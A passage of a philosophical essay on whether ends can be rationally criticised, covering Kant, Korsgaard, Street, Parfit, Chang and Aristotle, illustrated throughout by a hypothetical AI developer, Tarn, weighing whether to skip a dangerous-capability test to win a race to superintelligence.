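For Kant, an imperative is a rule about what an imperfect will ought to do. Imperatives wouldn't apply to a perfectly good will, because it would do the right thing anyway. He divides hypothetical imperatives into rules of skill, which serve ends a person may or may not have, and counsels of prudence, which serve happiness. The instruction to divide a line in half by drawing two arcs from its endpoints is a rule of skill. Counsels of prudence are less exact, because people don't know for certain what would make them happy. Someone who seeks wealth may find that it brings worry and envy, for example, and a long life may turn out to be miserable.

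Kant thinks it is fairly easy to explain why hypothetical imperatives bind us. He argues that someone who wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason governs what he does. Willing an end is more than wanting it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can want a BMW and coherently refuse the kind of job that would pay for it, because he has never set out to get the car.

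Giving up an end releases us from a hypothetical imperative but not from a categorical one, so it is harder to see why a categorical imperative should bind anyone. Kant admits that no example could prove that one exists. A man who never makes a false promise may be following a moral law, or he may be afraid of losing his credit. Similarly, a developer that tests every model might do so only because it fears its regulators. It would then have no reason to test a model the regulators would never hear about.

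Kant therefore first asks what a categorical imperative would have to contain if there were one. We can't know what a hypothetical imperative requires until we know which end it serves. A categorical imperative depends on no end, so Kant thinks it can require only that we act on principles that could hold as laws for everyone. He calls the principle a person acts on a *maxim*. His formula is that we should act only on maxims that we could at the same time will to be universal laws.

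Kant says that this shows only what a categorical imperative would be like. The Stanford entry reports an objection from the philosopher Philippa Foot: a rule of etiquette or of a club may apply to you whatever your ends are, and yet you may have no reason to follow it. A Kantian therefore has to show that moral rules, unlike club rules, give you a reason to follow them whatever your ends are.

### Two ends that are also duties

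In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that some ends are duties. He reasons that every action has an end, so if all ends were optional, every command to act would depend on an end the agent could drop, and no command could be categorical. If there is a categorical imperative, then, at least one end must be required of us.

Kant names two such ends, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. Perfection means developing one's abilities and moral character. He leaves out one's own happiness because people pursue it anyway, and he thinks a duty is something we have to make ourselves do. He leaves out other people's perfection because it consists partly in choosing their own ends, which nobody can do for them.

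The *Groundwork* has an example of each duty. One man has a talent but prefers amusement to developing it. Another is doing well, sees struggling people he could easily help, and thinks it has nothing to do with him. Kant concedes that the human race could survive if everybody thought like this, and might even do better than it does now, when people talk about kindness but cheat whenever they can. But the second man can't will that everyone think this way, since he will sometimes need help himself.

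The philosopher Barbara Herman (2007) argues that some moral requirements apply first to ends and only secondarily to actions, and she bases them on principles of rational willing. Many people find this odd because they expect morality to limit how we pursue the things we care about, not to dictate what we care about. A developer might keep every safety rule and still treat the welfare of the people its products affect as merely a public relations problem. A critic who looked only at its actions might find nothing wrong, but a Kantian could object to what it cares about.

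However, an instrumentalist can agree with Kant that a categorical imperative requires ends that nobody may drop, deny that there are any such ends, and conclude that there is no categorical imperative. To answer this, a Kantian needs a starting point that the instrumentalist already accepts.

### From the means back to the end

Korsgaard starts from the rule that we should take the means to our ends. The previous section described her conclusion in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, that this rule binds us only if we are also under requirements about which ends to have. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, defends a similar view and connects it to morality. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

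1. To will an end is to set yourself to bring it about, which is more than wanting it.
2. You can bring something about only by using means, so willing an end commits you to taking the means.
3. You have a reason to take the means only if you have a reason to pursue the end.
4. So if you think that you ought to take the means, you must take the end to be worth pursuing.
5. Your judgement that the end is worth pursuing rests on some principle, and you can ask whether you should accept that principle.
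6. A principle that is truly your own choice, and not the effect of outside influences, is one that you could accept as a law for anyone in your circumstances.

Korsgaard's example is a person who exercises in order to be healthy. The desire for health may prompt him to consider exercising, but in her view he has a reason to exercise only if he sets himself to be healthy. If he had a duty to look after his health, he would have the same reason even without the desire. She adds that the end and the means must both be permissible before the rule about means can require anything. Tarn's advisers would therefore have to show that racing and skipping the test are both permissible before they could argue that Tarn must skip the test because it intends to win.

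Critics reject different steps of the argument. Finlay rejects the second step, because he thinks that someone who refuses the means never willed the end. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, rejects the step from choosing an end to thinking it worthwhile, because people often choose what they believe they should not. On the first warm day of the summer term, a lecturer skips his class to go to the beach, without accepting that the pleasure is any reason to skip it. An angry person may even do something *because* it is bad. Such people can be very clever about means, as many of us are when we put off work that we consider important.

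Korsgaard replies that we can distinguish a person's choice from something that merely happens in his body only if the choice involves a general principle, which he could fail to live up to. Wallace grants that a choice must have some general content, since it is a plan that one can fail to carry out. But he points out that a person can adopt a plan without approving of it. For example, a researcher might spend years working brilliantly for Tarn while thinking that the race should never have started.

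Wallace seems to be right about this, and it weakens Korsgaard's claim that the rule about means depends on endorsing the end. It does less to protect Tarn from criticism. Someone who pursues an end she thinks bad has already conceded that it can be criticised. If she thinks it good, she has made a judgement that other people can dispute without yet needing the Kantian claim that some ends bind everyone.

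That claim depends on the sixth step. Korsgaard acknowledges that Kant still had to prove the connection between choosing one's own principles and morality. Generality alone is too weak to establish that connection. Wallace notes that if being in the mood for an action film gives me a reason to see one, then I accept that other people in that mood have a similar reason, at least when choosing an evening's entertainment. A director of Tarn could likewise accept that every developer, including the rival, has a reason to try to win, and still try to beat the rival without being confused, just as two tennis players can.

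### If every developer skipped the test

Kant's universal law test is more demanding than the director's even-handedness. It requires her to imagine everyone acting on her maxim and to ask whether she could still will it. Kant's best-known example is the false promise to repay a loan. If everyone short of money made such promises, nobody would believe them, so they would no longer get anyone a loan.

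Tarn's maxim might be "I will skip the test for dangerous capabilities in order to get ahead of my rivals". Suppose the test takes six weeks. Tarn gains six weeks on its rivals if it alone skips the test, but it gains no lead if every developer does. So Tarn cannot consistently will both that everyone act on its maxim and that the maxim serve its purpose. Korsgaard argued in an earlier essay that Kant's test is best understood in this way, so that a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its end once everyone acted on the maxim.

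Kant also observes that people who do wrong usually want the opposite of their maxim to remain a universal law, with an exception for themselves. Tarn, likewise, needs its rivals to keep testing, or at least to keep losing the time that testing takes.

Yet the same reasoning seems to rule out innocent behaviour. A company whose engineers work at weekends to get ahead would also gain no lead if everyone's engineers did, but working at weekends need not be wrong. A Kantian can answer that this company doesn't think its rivals are obliged to rest, whereas Tarn, if it signed up to the usual safety frameworks, probably does think that developers ought to test, and exempts itself. The difference is real, but it relies on a prior belief that developers owe people the test. The universal law formula is therefore more useful for showing that Tarn makes an unjustified exception for itself than for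 explaining why testing matters.

The formula also counts against skipping the test *in order to win*, but not against the aim of winning. Everyone can try to be first, as runners in a race do, even though only one will succeed.

A common objection is that an agent can redescribe its maxim so that everyone could adopt it. Tarn might say that its maxim is to skip the test whenever a company called Tarn, with three directors, has a rival six months behind. Only Tarn fits this description, so it would keep its lead even if everyone adopted the maxim.

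The usual reply is that a maxim is the principle an agent actually acts on, not just any true description of what it does. We can tell whether a detail belongs in the maxim by asking whether the agent would have acted differently without it. Tarn would still skip the test under another name or with a fourth director, so neither its name nor its number of directors belongs in the maxim.

A sincere but narrow maxim is harder to deal with, because it might seem to pass if only one company can fit its description. Tarn may honestly believe that it is the most careful developer, that a reckless one is close behind, and that the most careful developer should skip a test to keep the reckless one from winning. Kant says that a maxim often reflects the agent's ignorance, and he words the borrower's maxim in terms of what the man *believes* about his situation. Tarn's maxim should therefore cover every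 developer that believes it is the most careful, even though only one can be. If most developers believe this, most will skip the test, and Tarn's advantage will largely disappear. This reply is weaker if Tarn has unusually good evidence that it is the most careful, and a Kantian would then have to look for another fault.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Kant's second formula, which concerns people more directly, is that we should treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". By "humanity" he means the capacity to reason and to set ends. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* reports that Korsgaard considers this formula the stricter of the two. She thinks that whatever violates the universal law formula also violates the humanity formula, but not the other way round.

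Kant argues that each of us necessarily regards our own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so on the same ground. Korsgaard develops this argument and, according to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value*, holds that rational agents confer value on the projects they take up. On this view, if my projects matter because I chose them, then I must matter as someone who can choose, and so must everyone else who can. A sceptic can reply that she does value her own capacity to choose, but because it is hers. Kant offers the claim about other people as a postulate at this stage and promises the grounds later in the book.

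If we accept the formula, it applies most clearly to deception. The man who makes a false promise uses the lender for a purpose the lender can't share, because the lender would refuse if he knew about it. Similarly, if Tarn released an untested model, told its customers it was safe, and planned to learn about the dangers from what happened to them, Tarn would be using them as test subjects without telling them.

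Most of the people at risk would not be customers, though. If someone used Tarn's model to make a biological weapon, the victims might never have heard of Tarn. Tarn would not have used them as a means, just as a speeding driver does not use the pedestrians he endangers. But a Kantian can say that Tarn failed to treat them as ends, because it treated their lives as no limit on its plans.

A rule against ever putting others at risk without their consent would forbid most of modern life, including driving, air travel and chemical manufacturing. A more plausible standard is whether the people at risk could reasonably share the purpose that the risk serves. Many people might accept a small, well-understood danger for the sake of new medicines, but it is harder to see why they would accept one so that Tarn could be first instead of an equally careful company. By skipping the test, Tarn would also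 make it harder for anybody to know how big the danger was.

This standard still doesn't settle how much risk is too much. Kant holds that things with a price can be replaced by something equivalent, while persons have a dignity and no equivalent. This distinction explains why a Kantian would object to the expected-utility table in the previous section, where a large enough chance of winning could make up for any finite loss. But if nothing can make up for a person's death, it is unclear why we may accept even the tiny risk of death that comes with driving to work. The *Groundwork* raises the question of when someone may risk his life to preserve it, but postpones the answer.

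The humanity formula gives a stronger basis for judging some final ends. Someone who wanted to be first in order to take over the world would aim to replace everyone else's choices with her own, and the people she ruled could not share that end. The founder who would be glad to see humanity disappear is an even clearer case. A safer method would not answer the objection to her, because the objection is to what she wants to bring about.

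### Why be an agent?

She can still ask why she should care about the formula. Korsgaard's answer is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Korsgaard compares an action to a house. A house is for shelter, so one that lets in the rain is bad by the standards that make it a house, and its builder can't excuse it by saying he prefers a different standard. Korsgaard thinks actions have two such standards. An action has to be effective, or the agent hasn't brought anything about, and it has to follow from a principle the agent has chosen for herself, or the effect isn't really hers. The first standard gives us the rule about means, and the second, if her argument succeeds, gives us morality.

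David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) objects to this strategy. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that being an agent involves following certain norms, but he asks why anyone should be an agent rather than a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aims or norms the constitutivist builds into agency. Someone who moves chess pieces around without trying to win may not count as playing chess, but it doesn't follow that he ought to try to win, because he may have no reason to play chess. Tarn's founder could likewise say that if only people who respect humanity count as agents, then she isn't one and sees no reason to become one.

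Constitutivists reply that agency isn't a game we can decline to play. Luca Ferrero argues that even asking whether to be an agent is an exercise of agency, so nobody can raise the question from outside agency. Korsgaard makes a similar point with a thought experiment, though she is not answering Enoch. She imagines that a device in your brain determines everything you think today. You decide to work all morning, then realise that the device must have made you decide that. You rebel and go shopping, then realise that this too must have come from the device. These thoughts can't help you decide what to do, so you have to ignore the device and choose as if you were free.

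This is a good reason to think that, in some sense, we can't stop being agents. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to play it well. Even if the constitutivist can meet that objection, they still have to explain which kind of agency is inescapable. The founder certainly can't avoid making decisions, but she seems able to make them, and to carry them out with great skill, without respecting anyone. Agency is inescapable if it means only deciding and acting, but then it contains little morality. If it also includes respect for other people, she appears to have escaped it already. To show that she hasn't, a constitutivist has to prove that even the barest kind of decision carries a commitment to other people.

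### Agency without fixed ends

Sharon Street doubts that anyone can prove this, although she, like Korsgaard, is a constructivist. Constructivists think that there are truths about what we have reason to do, but that these truths depend on the point of view of beings who value things. Street also agrees with Korsgaard that some commitments are part of valuing. If someone claims that she has conclusive reason to reach the summit and knows that she has to climb to reach it, but insists that she has no reason at all to climb, she doesn't really believe the first claim.

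Street thinks the nature of agency can establish little more than this. It determines what follows from the values an agent already has, but it doesn't supply any particular values. Those come from our biology, our upbringing and the accidents of our lives. She accepts the uncomfortable consequence. If Caligula were perfectly consistent, valued other people's suffering above everything and had made no mistake about the facts, he would have reason to torture them, though the rest of us would have every reason to stop him.

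Under Street's view, critics can still examine Tarn's aim thoroughly. They can ask whether it holds up against everything else Tarn's directors value, and most people value many things that a reckless race would threaten. But critics can't promise that every possible developer would fail this test, and the founder might pass it.

Some Kantians reply that every agent must value certain things, because nobody can pursue any end without them. Alan Gewirth argued that each of us needs freedom and a basic level of well-being to act at all, so each of us has to claim them as rights. And since I claim them simply because I am an agent, I have to grant that other agents can claim them too. The premise about what we need is plausible, since Tarn's founder can't build anything if somebody locks her up. But it doesn't follow that she has a right to her freedom. If she claims only that she needs it,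 she can consistently admit that other people need theirs and do nothing about it.

Kantians have not yet shown that a consistent agent must care about other people. Their account may still describe morality well for people who do care, including nearly everyone a critic is likely to argue with. Tarn's directors would probably be ashamed to admit in public that they had aimed at something without considering the people it might kill.

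### What the duties leave open

Even if we accept the whole Kantian position, we can't work out from it what Tarn should build. Kant distinguishes strict duties, such as the duty not to make false promises, from wide ones, such as the duty to help others. We may not make exceptions to a strict duty just because we would like to. A wide duty requires us to have a certain end but leaves us room to decide how, and how much, to pursue it. We still may not ignore it when we are busy, though Kant explains in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that we may limit one duty by another, as when someone gives less to strangers because her parents need her.

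If the directors must make the happiness of others one of their ends, they can pursue it by building superintelligence, provided they respect everyone's rights. They can also pursue it by making a cheap hearing aid, or by closing the company and teaching mathematics. So a developer who says that it *must* build superintelligence because of the good it would do is claiming more than the duty to help others can support. That duty rarely requires one particular project, and it is unlikely to require a speculative and dangerous one. Kant also thought that people should decide for themselves what their happiness consists in, though we may refuse to give them things that we don't think will make them happy. So Tarn can't define "benefiting humanity" to suit its own plans.

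The prohibitions are more definite. Modern readers of the *Groundwork* often point out that the universal law formula mostly rules out maxims and seldom yields positive duties by itself. Korsgaard explains how a prohibition can become a requirement. If you have to say something and you may not lie, you must tell the truth. Likewise, if Tarn is going to release its model and may not skip the test, it must run the test, though it could also decide not to release the model.

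Some aims are excluded altogether, including ruling over everyone else, getting rid of humanity, and pursuing any project with complete indifference to the people it affects. The aim of simply being first is not obviously one of them. A developer might want to win as a chess player does, and give up the game as soon as winning required it to wrong someone. Tarn fails this condition if it would rather skip the test than lose. Its fault is then how much it is willing to do to other people in order to win, and it could correct that and still hope to be first.

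## The view that ends answer to what is worth pursuing

Suppose Tarn now runs every test and no longer wrongs anyone, but still hopes to build superintelligence first. A Kantian may have no further complaint, but a defender of a value-based theory will ask what would be good about being first. Perhaps Tarn would be more careful than its rival, or would find cures sooner. On this view, Tarn hasn't yet given a reason if it can say only that it wants to be first.

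### Wanting something and having a reason to pursue it

Warren Quinn imagined a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and silence doesn't bother him. A simple desire-based theory implies that he has some reason to turn the radios on, but to most people his urge seems more like a twitch. A desire-based theorist can answer that only some desires give reasons, such as those that would survive reflection. This answer is fair, but reflecting on the urge seems to involve asking whether turning on radios is worth doing.

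T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argues that when we want something, we usually see some feature of it as counting in its favour. Someone convinced that her old computer does everything she needs may still keep looking at advertisements for new ones. Her wanting a new computer doesn't improve the case for buying it, but she would have a reason to buy one if the old one couldn't run a program she needed. Scanlon also thinks that to call a thing valuable is to say that it has other features that give us reasons. The relief a painkiller brings is a reason to take it, and its being good isn't a further reason. So both a critic and a defender of Tarn have to point to particular features of its aim.

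Joseph Raz connects this view with what people want for themselves. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that a life goes well through success in worthwhile pursuits, so even a successful gambler may have a less successful life than a livestock farmer. People adopt goals because they believe those goals are good in some way. If Tarn's staff spent ten years becoming the first to build superintelligence and then found that it had helped nobody, few of them would take comfort in having been first.

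### Future Tuesdays and future agony

Derek Parfit offered two arguments that wanting something is not enough to make it worth pursuing. The first, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a slightly painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will feel the pain, and he has no superstition about Tuesdays.

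Parfit's man has his facts right and his means would work, so Hume could not call his preference unreasonable, yet it seems irrational. If it is, people can go wrong in what they ultimately care about. He distinguishes between things that don't differ in any way that could matter. One of Tarn's directors might make a similar mistake if she counted deaths from misuse of its model as bad only when the victims lived in countries where Tarn had customers. She might say that those deaths are worse for business, but then her concern is for the business. If she claims to care about the deaths themselves, a death can't matter less because the victim lived in a country where Tarn had no customers.

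Parfit's other argument, from *On What Matters* (2011), is about a person who lacks a concern altogether:

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony.
2. If reasons depend only on present desires, someone who has no present desire that avoiding the agony would serve has no such reason.
3. So reasons don't depend only on present desires.

Parfit answers the objection that nobody is like this by pointing to the many people who believed that sinners would suffer agony in Hell, but who tried to stop sinning only when they fell ill and Hell seemed near. Even if nobody were like this, a theory of reasons should also give the right answer about people who might exist.

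A better reply is that the person *will* want the agony to stop once it begins, and that a desire-based theory can count future desires too. The theory can then say the person has a reason to avoid the agony, but the theorist must explain why a desire someone doesn't yet have should bear on what they do today. Yonatan Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, finds the same puzzle in everyday examples such as smoking, driving fast and going without health insurance. We think our future selves matter a great deal in such decisions, but it can also seem that they matter only if we care about them now.

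The Tuesday case is meant to show that a pattern of final ends can be arbitrary, and the agony argument that someone can be at fault for lacking an end. But both concern a person's own future, and the founder who would gladly see humanity disappear may look after her own future well. Parfit thought that other people's suffering gives us reasons too. A value-based critic would tell her that the people who would die have lives worth living, and that this counts against her aim whether or not she cares. This critic has to defend a claim about value that the founder rejects, but doesn't have to show, as the Kantian does, that she contradicts herself.

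### Strange but not mistaken

Sharon Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula would have reason to torture people, and she takes a similar view of Parfit's man. In her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference," she argues that if we imagine him in enough detail, he looks strange but not mistaken.

In Parfit's version, the man cares about his pain in the normal way while Tuesday lasts, so his plans conflict. He books the operation on Monday and tries to cancel it at midnight. In Street's version, the man, whom she calls Indy, doesn't mind the pain even when Tuesday comes. She supposes that some odd evolutionary history makes him feel detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals. It is quite sensible for Indy to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

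Richard Chappell replies, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that Indy isn't the man we were asked to judge, because his preference follows a change in his experience, not the day of the week. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Chappell then offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when his captors will trick him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems sensible.

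Chappell is right that Indy seems reasonable only because he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. But Street can still say that a man who knowingly chose the worse suffering would be coherent and not mistaken, though he would alarm the rest of us. She and Parfit would then agree on everything about his psychology and disagree only about whether the coming agony gives him a reason to avoid it. Most people find it very hard to believe that it doesn't. This is some evidence for Parfit, though its strength depends on where such convictions come from.

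### Values that evolution gave us

Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection has shaped our convictions about what is worth pursuing. Street thinks this is a serious problem for realists, who believe that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. The paper starts from the observation that people nearly everywhere think they have reason to survive, look after their children and return favours. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that killing another male's offspring was called for, and our considered moral judgements would probably have been different too.

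Realists have to explain how these evolutionary pressures are related to the truths they believe in. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Street argues that careful reflection can't fix this, because we always test some of our values against others, and evolution has influenced them all.

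Alternatively, our ancestors may have survived partly because they could recognise what they had reason to do. Parfit suggested something like this when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the giraffe's long neck. Street objects that this is a scientific hypothesis and that a better one is available. On that hypothesis, parents who felt they had reason to feed their children left more descendants whether or not the feeling was correct, so its truth adds nothing to the explanation. She concludes that we should give up realism for a view like her constructivism.

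Pain seems to be the realist's best example of something that is bad whatever we think of it. Street replies with another dilemma. If pain is just a certain sensation, a drug might make a patient enjoy it, and it is odd to insist that he would still have a reason to stop it. If a sensation counts as pain only when the person having it dislikes it, its badness depends on an attitude after all.

Some realists defend the hypothesis that Street rejects. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, tries to defend realism without it. He first supposes that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and that pain is usually bad. Evolution led us to value food, company and our children's welfare largely by making us enjoy them. By making them enjoyable, it also made them good for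 us, so our beliefs would match the truth even though nobody had detected any truths. If pleasure usually isn't good or pain usually isn't bad, most of our beliefs about value are probably false, but Skarsaune thinks that everyone, realist or not, should then accept this.

He also thinks that Street has misdescribed her opponents. Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel claimed that the badness of pain doesn't depend on our *beliefs* about whether it is bad. They never claimed that pain would be bad even if nobody minded it. This answers Street's dilemma about pain and preserves Parfit's argument about agony, since people hate agony while they are in it.

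Skarsaune's answer works less well for values that have little to do with pleasure or pain, such as fairness. He says that evolution has less influence on our beliefs about these values, and points out that Christian ethics rejects returning harm for harm and that most people he knows reject favouring their own group. Street could reply that people reject these things because of other values that evolution also shaped. Her argument makes it harder to claim that anything matters regardless of what any creature feels. It is much less useful for defending a reckless developer, whose critics are mostly worried about suffering and death.

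Skarsaune's evolutionary story may help those critics, because she lists social status among the things evolution made us enjoy. If Tarn's directors find it obvious that being first is worth a great deal, they should be a little suspicious of that intuition, since animals that evolved to compete for rank would feel the same whether or not winning was worth what they gave up for it.

### Disputed value and unknown value

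People can judge the value of a company's aims without agreeing on what value is. Parfit and Street disagree about what makes agony bad, but neither doubts that it is bad for nearly everyone. Doctors can likewise agree that a patient needs treatment without agreeing on a definition of health. Tarn's defenders might still object that nobody should judge a company by its value while philosophers disagree about what value is, but that would also rule out praise. A company that tells recruits its work will benefit humanity has already made a claim about value, so it can't call the subject too controversial when someone disputes the claim.

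The objection is more convincing for difficult comparisons, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical progress. Informed and decent people disagree about that, and a critic who claims to know the exact answer deserves little trust. But that disagreement doesn't make every aim equally hard to judge.

An aim whose value we don't know is different from an aim that has no value. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory and that nobody was likely to for many years. Within four decades it was the basis of new methods of encryption. Someone who called number theory useless in 1940 would have been wrong, because its uses just hadn't been found yet. By contrast, a company might want to train the model with the most parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI system, only to hold the record, without caring whether the model can do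 anything. We can understand this aim completely and still find no value in it.

A developer has reason to stop pursuing a worthless aim, but if it doesn't know whether the aim is worthwhile, it has reason to find out, to prefer steps it can reverse and to avoid staking much on the answer. A critic who shows that nobody knows what an aim is worth hasn't shown that it is worthless. But if the aim is dangerous, the developer can't defend it by pointing out that nobody has proved it worthless.

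### Doubts about general intelligence

In August 2026 a paper questioned the worth of AGI itself. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that people who want to build AGI take it for granted that general intelligence is extremely valuable, and that evolutionary history gives them little support. His main premises are:

1. Some forms of life without general intelligence have lasted far longer than we have. Cyanobacteria have existed for at least 2.7 billion years and horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000.
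2. Mass extinctions have not favoured clever animals. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, small animals with varied diets and places to shelter did best.
3. General intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that has it. Nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics are possible because our power to change the world has outrun our ability to foresee the results.
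4. An artificial general intelligence would share this feature even if its goals matched ours.
5. When an action might do irreversible harm, the people who propose it should have to show that the risks are manageable.

Klotz concludes that developers must justify building AGI at all and also show that they can build it safely. He doesn't call for a ban. He also considers a bolder claim, that general intelligence does a species more harm than good in the long run, but says the evidence can't establish it.

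The first premise compares a single species, *Homo sapiens*, with cyanobacteria and horseshoe crabs, which are whole groups that have included many species. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, so ours, at 300,000 years, is not yet old enough to count as a success or a failure. Klotz acknowledges that we notice the ancient lineages because they survived. Nearly all species that ever lived are extinct, and general intelligence had nothing to do with most of those extinctions.

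The second premise is weaker still. No animal with general intelligence went through any of the five great mass extinctions, so they can't show whether such intelligence helps a species survive. Klotz observes that the studies he cites don't include cognitive complexity among the traits that might explain survival. But if researchers didn't examine a trait, their results can't show that it made no difference. Klotz accepts that a more intelligent species might have deflected the asteroid but calls this speculation. The claim that intelligence wouldn't have helped is also speculation.

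The third premise matters most, and it doesn't depend on the example of horseshoe crabs. People have acquired several ways to destroy themselves, mostly within a century, and there is no obvious reason to think they won't find more. But humans are our only case, and it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes from intelligence and how much from rivalry between states. This also makes the fourth premise uncertain. Klotz himself holds that intelligence always operates in a particular situation and that we can't assess its value in the abstract. If so, we can't assume that what happened to humans will happen to machines that people design and supervise. He admits that the analogy is imperfect and puts the burden of proof on the builders.

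Another difficulty is that lasting a long time is different from being worthwhile. Horseshoe crabs have been around for hundreds of millions of years, but that doesn't make their lives enviable. Klotz knows this, and grants that intelligence makes understanding, beauty and moral thought possible. But he claims that the practical case for AGI, that it would solve problems and improve people's lives, is about survival. This seems wrong, because a cure for migraine would be well worth having even if it didn't help our species survive any longer.

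Klotz has another argument that doesn't rely on evolution. If AGI systems could be conscious, their makers would owe them something like what parents owe their children, including a decent chance of a good life. A developer that planned only to make such systems useful would leave out part of what its aim involves. This argument depends on whether machines can be conscious, which Klotz leaves open.

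His paper therefore gives good reason to think that developers don't know how valuable AGI would be, but hardly any to think that it would have no value. Not knowing this is still a problem for some developers' aims. If Tarn is willing to run a serious risk of catastrophe because it thinks more intelligence is obviously good, it is relying on something it doesn't know.

### Many worthwhile aims

A developer might know what aims are worth and still not know which one to choose. Ruth Chang argues in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such things *on a par*. One of her examples is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose neither seems more creative than the other. If they were equally creative, a slightly more creative Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo. But a slight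 improvement doesn't seem enough to put Mozart ahead, so the two weren't equal.

Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity, even though neither is more creative than the other and they aren't equally creative. She imagines Talentlessi, a very bad painter who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and then a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, that leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. It would be odd if one small step in that series made comparison with Mozart impossible.

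Suppose Tarn abandons the race and considers three projects that would cost about the same. One is a system that finds pancreatic cancer early from routine scans. Another gives towns on large rivers three days' warning of floods. The third is a model that would set the record for the most parameters. After studying the cancer and flood projects carefully, the directors can't say either is better. Then an engineer finds a way to give the towns one more hour of warning at no extra cost. The extra hour clearly improves the flood project, but doesn't make it better than the cancer project.

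| Comparison | Judgement | What Tarn may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Flood warning with the extra hour, or without it | The extra hour is better | The improved version |
| Cancer detection or flood warning | On a par | Either |
| Cancer detection or flood warning with the extra hour | On a par | Either |
| Either of these or the record | The record is worse | Not the record |

Cancer detection and flood warning are both eligible aims, so Tarn can choose the first and another company the second without either making a mistake. But anyone can criticise Tarn for choosing the record.

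If any two aims had to be either equal or ranked one above the other, companies would have much less freedom to choose between aims. Exact ties would be rare, and the smallest improvement to either aim would break them. Nearly every company would then have one best aim, and critics who judge aims would seem committed to saying what it was. This is hard to believe, and may be one reason people conclude that outsiders shouldn't judge aims at all. If Chang is right, critics can reject the idea of a single best aim and still say that some aims are bad.

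Raz reaches a similar result without parity. He thinks many worthwhile options can't be compared, and that we may choose among those that reasons make eligible. John Broome suggests instead that in such cases it is vague which option is better. Under either view, Tarn may choose cancer detection or flood warning. But if one project were definitely better and the directors just hadn't found out which, they would have reason to keep investigating, at least if the answer was worth the delay.

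A problem with parity is that switching between projects on a par can leave Tarn with a worse project than it started with. Tarn could start with the improved flood project, switch to cancer detection, and later switch to the original flood project. The sensible response is for Tarn to remember what it has turned down, since what it may choose now can depend on that.

Sometimes one aim is required. If Tarn discovers that a model it has already released is helping people make a biological weapon, it should stop this before it starts either project. Being hard to compare with detecting cancer also doesn't make the race to superintelligence eligible. Tarn should also compare the race with building the same technology more slowly. If the slower project would bring nearly all the benefits with much less danger, it is better, just as the flood warning is better with the extra hour. To defend the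 race, Tarn's directors would have to show that speed would bring something worth the added danger, such as keeping a careless rival from building the technology first.

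## The view that ends are corrected in deliberation

Suppose Tarn's directors are deciding whether being first is worth the danger, and find they disagree about what being first means. One has always pictured announcing a superintelligence before the rival does, while another wants hospitals to use Tarn's system before anyone else's. Neither can prove that her aim is ultimately worthwhile, but they can ask what each aim would involve and how well it fits with the other things they care about. Some philosophers think most reasoning about ends works this way. People begin with vague aims, make them more definite, and change them when they conflict or require giving up too much, without first having to prove that any end is ultimate.

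### Aristotle's doctor

The position grew partly out of an argument about a passage in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* that seems to contradict it: "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor, for example, takes healing for granted and works backwards from it until he reaches something he can do himself, much as a geometer analyses a figure he wants to construct. Aristotle adds that if people were always deliberating, they would have to go on forever.

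This is less like Hume than it sounds, because the Greek phrase that translators often render as "means" is literally closer to "things toward the end". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that this can cover two relations. A drug relieves pain by causing the relief, whereas friendship is part of a good life. Wiggins thinks that much deliberation is about what would count as achieving the end. A person may want a satisfying job or an interesting holiday and have only a hazy idea of what that would be. She needs a better description before she can look for means, and if the means turn out to be impossible or awful, she has to revise the description. Aristotle seems to allow for this later in the book, where he says that a wise person deliberates well about what makes for a good life in general.

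Aurel Kolnai had already gone further in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962). *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to him the view that all genuinely practical reasoning concerns ends. Which drug will cure an infection is a question of fact that someone could answer without caring whether anybody recovered. Whether to keep treating a dying patient who would rather be at home is a practical question, and a doctor can't answer it by assuming that the goal is to heal. But Kolnai's view seems too strong, because the hotel guest who sings on the windowsill while the building burns knows all the facts about the window and still fails at something practical.

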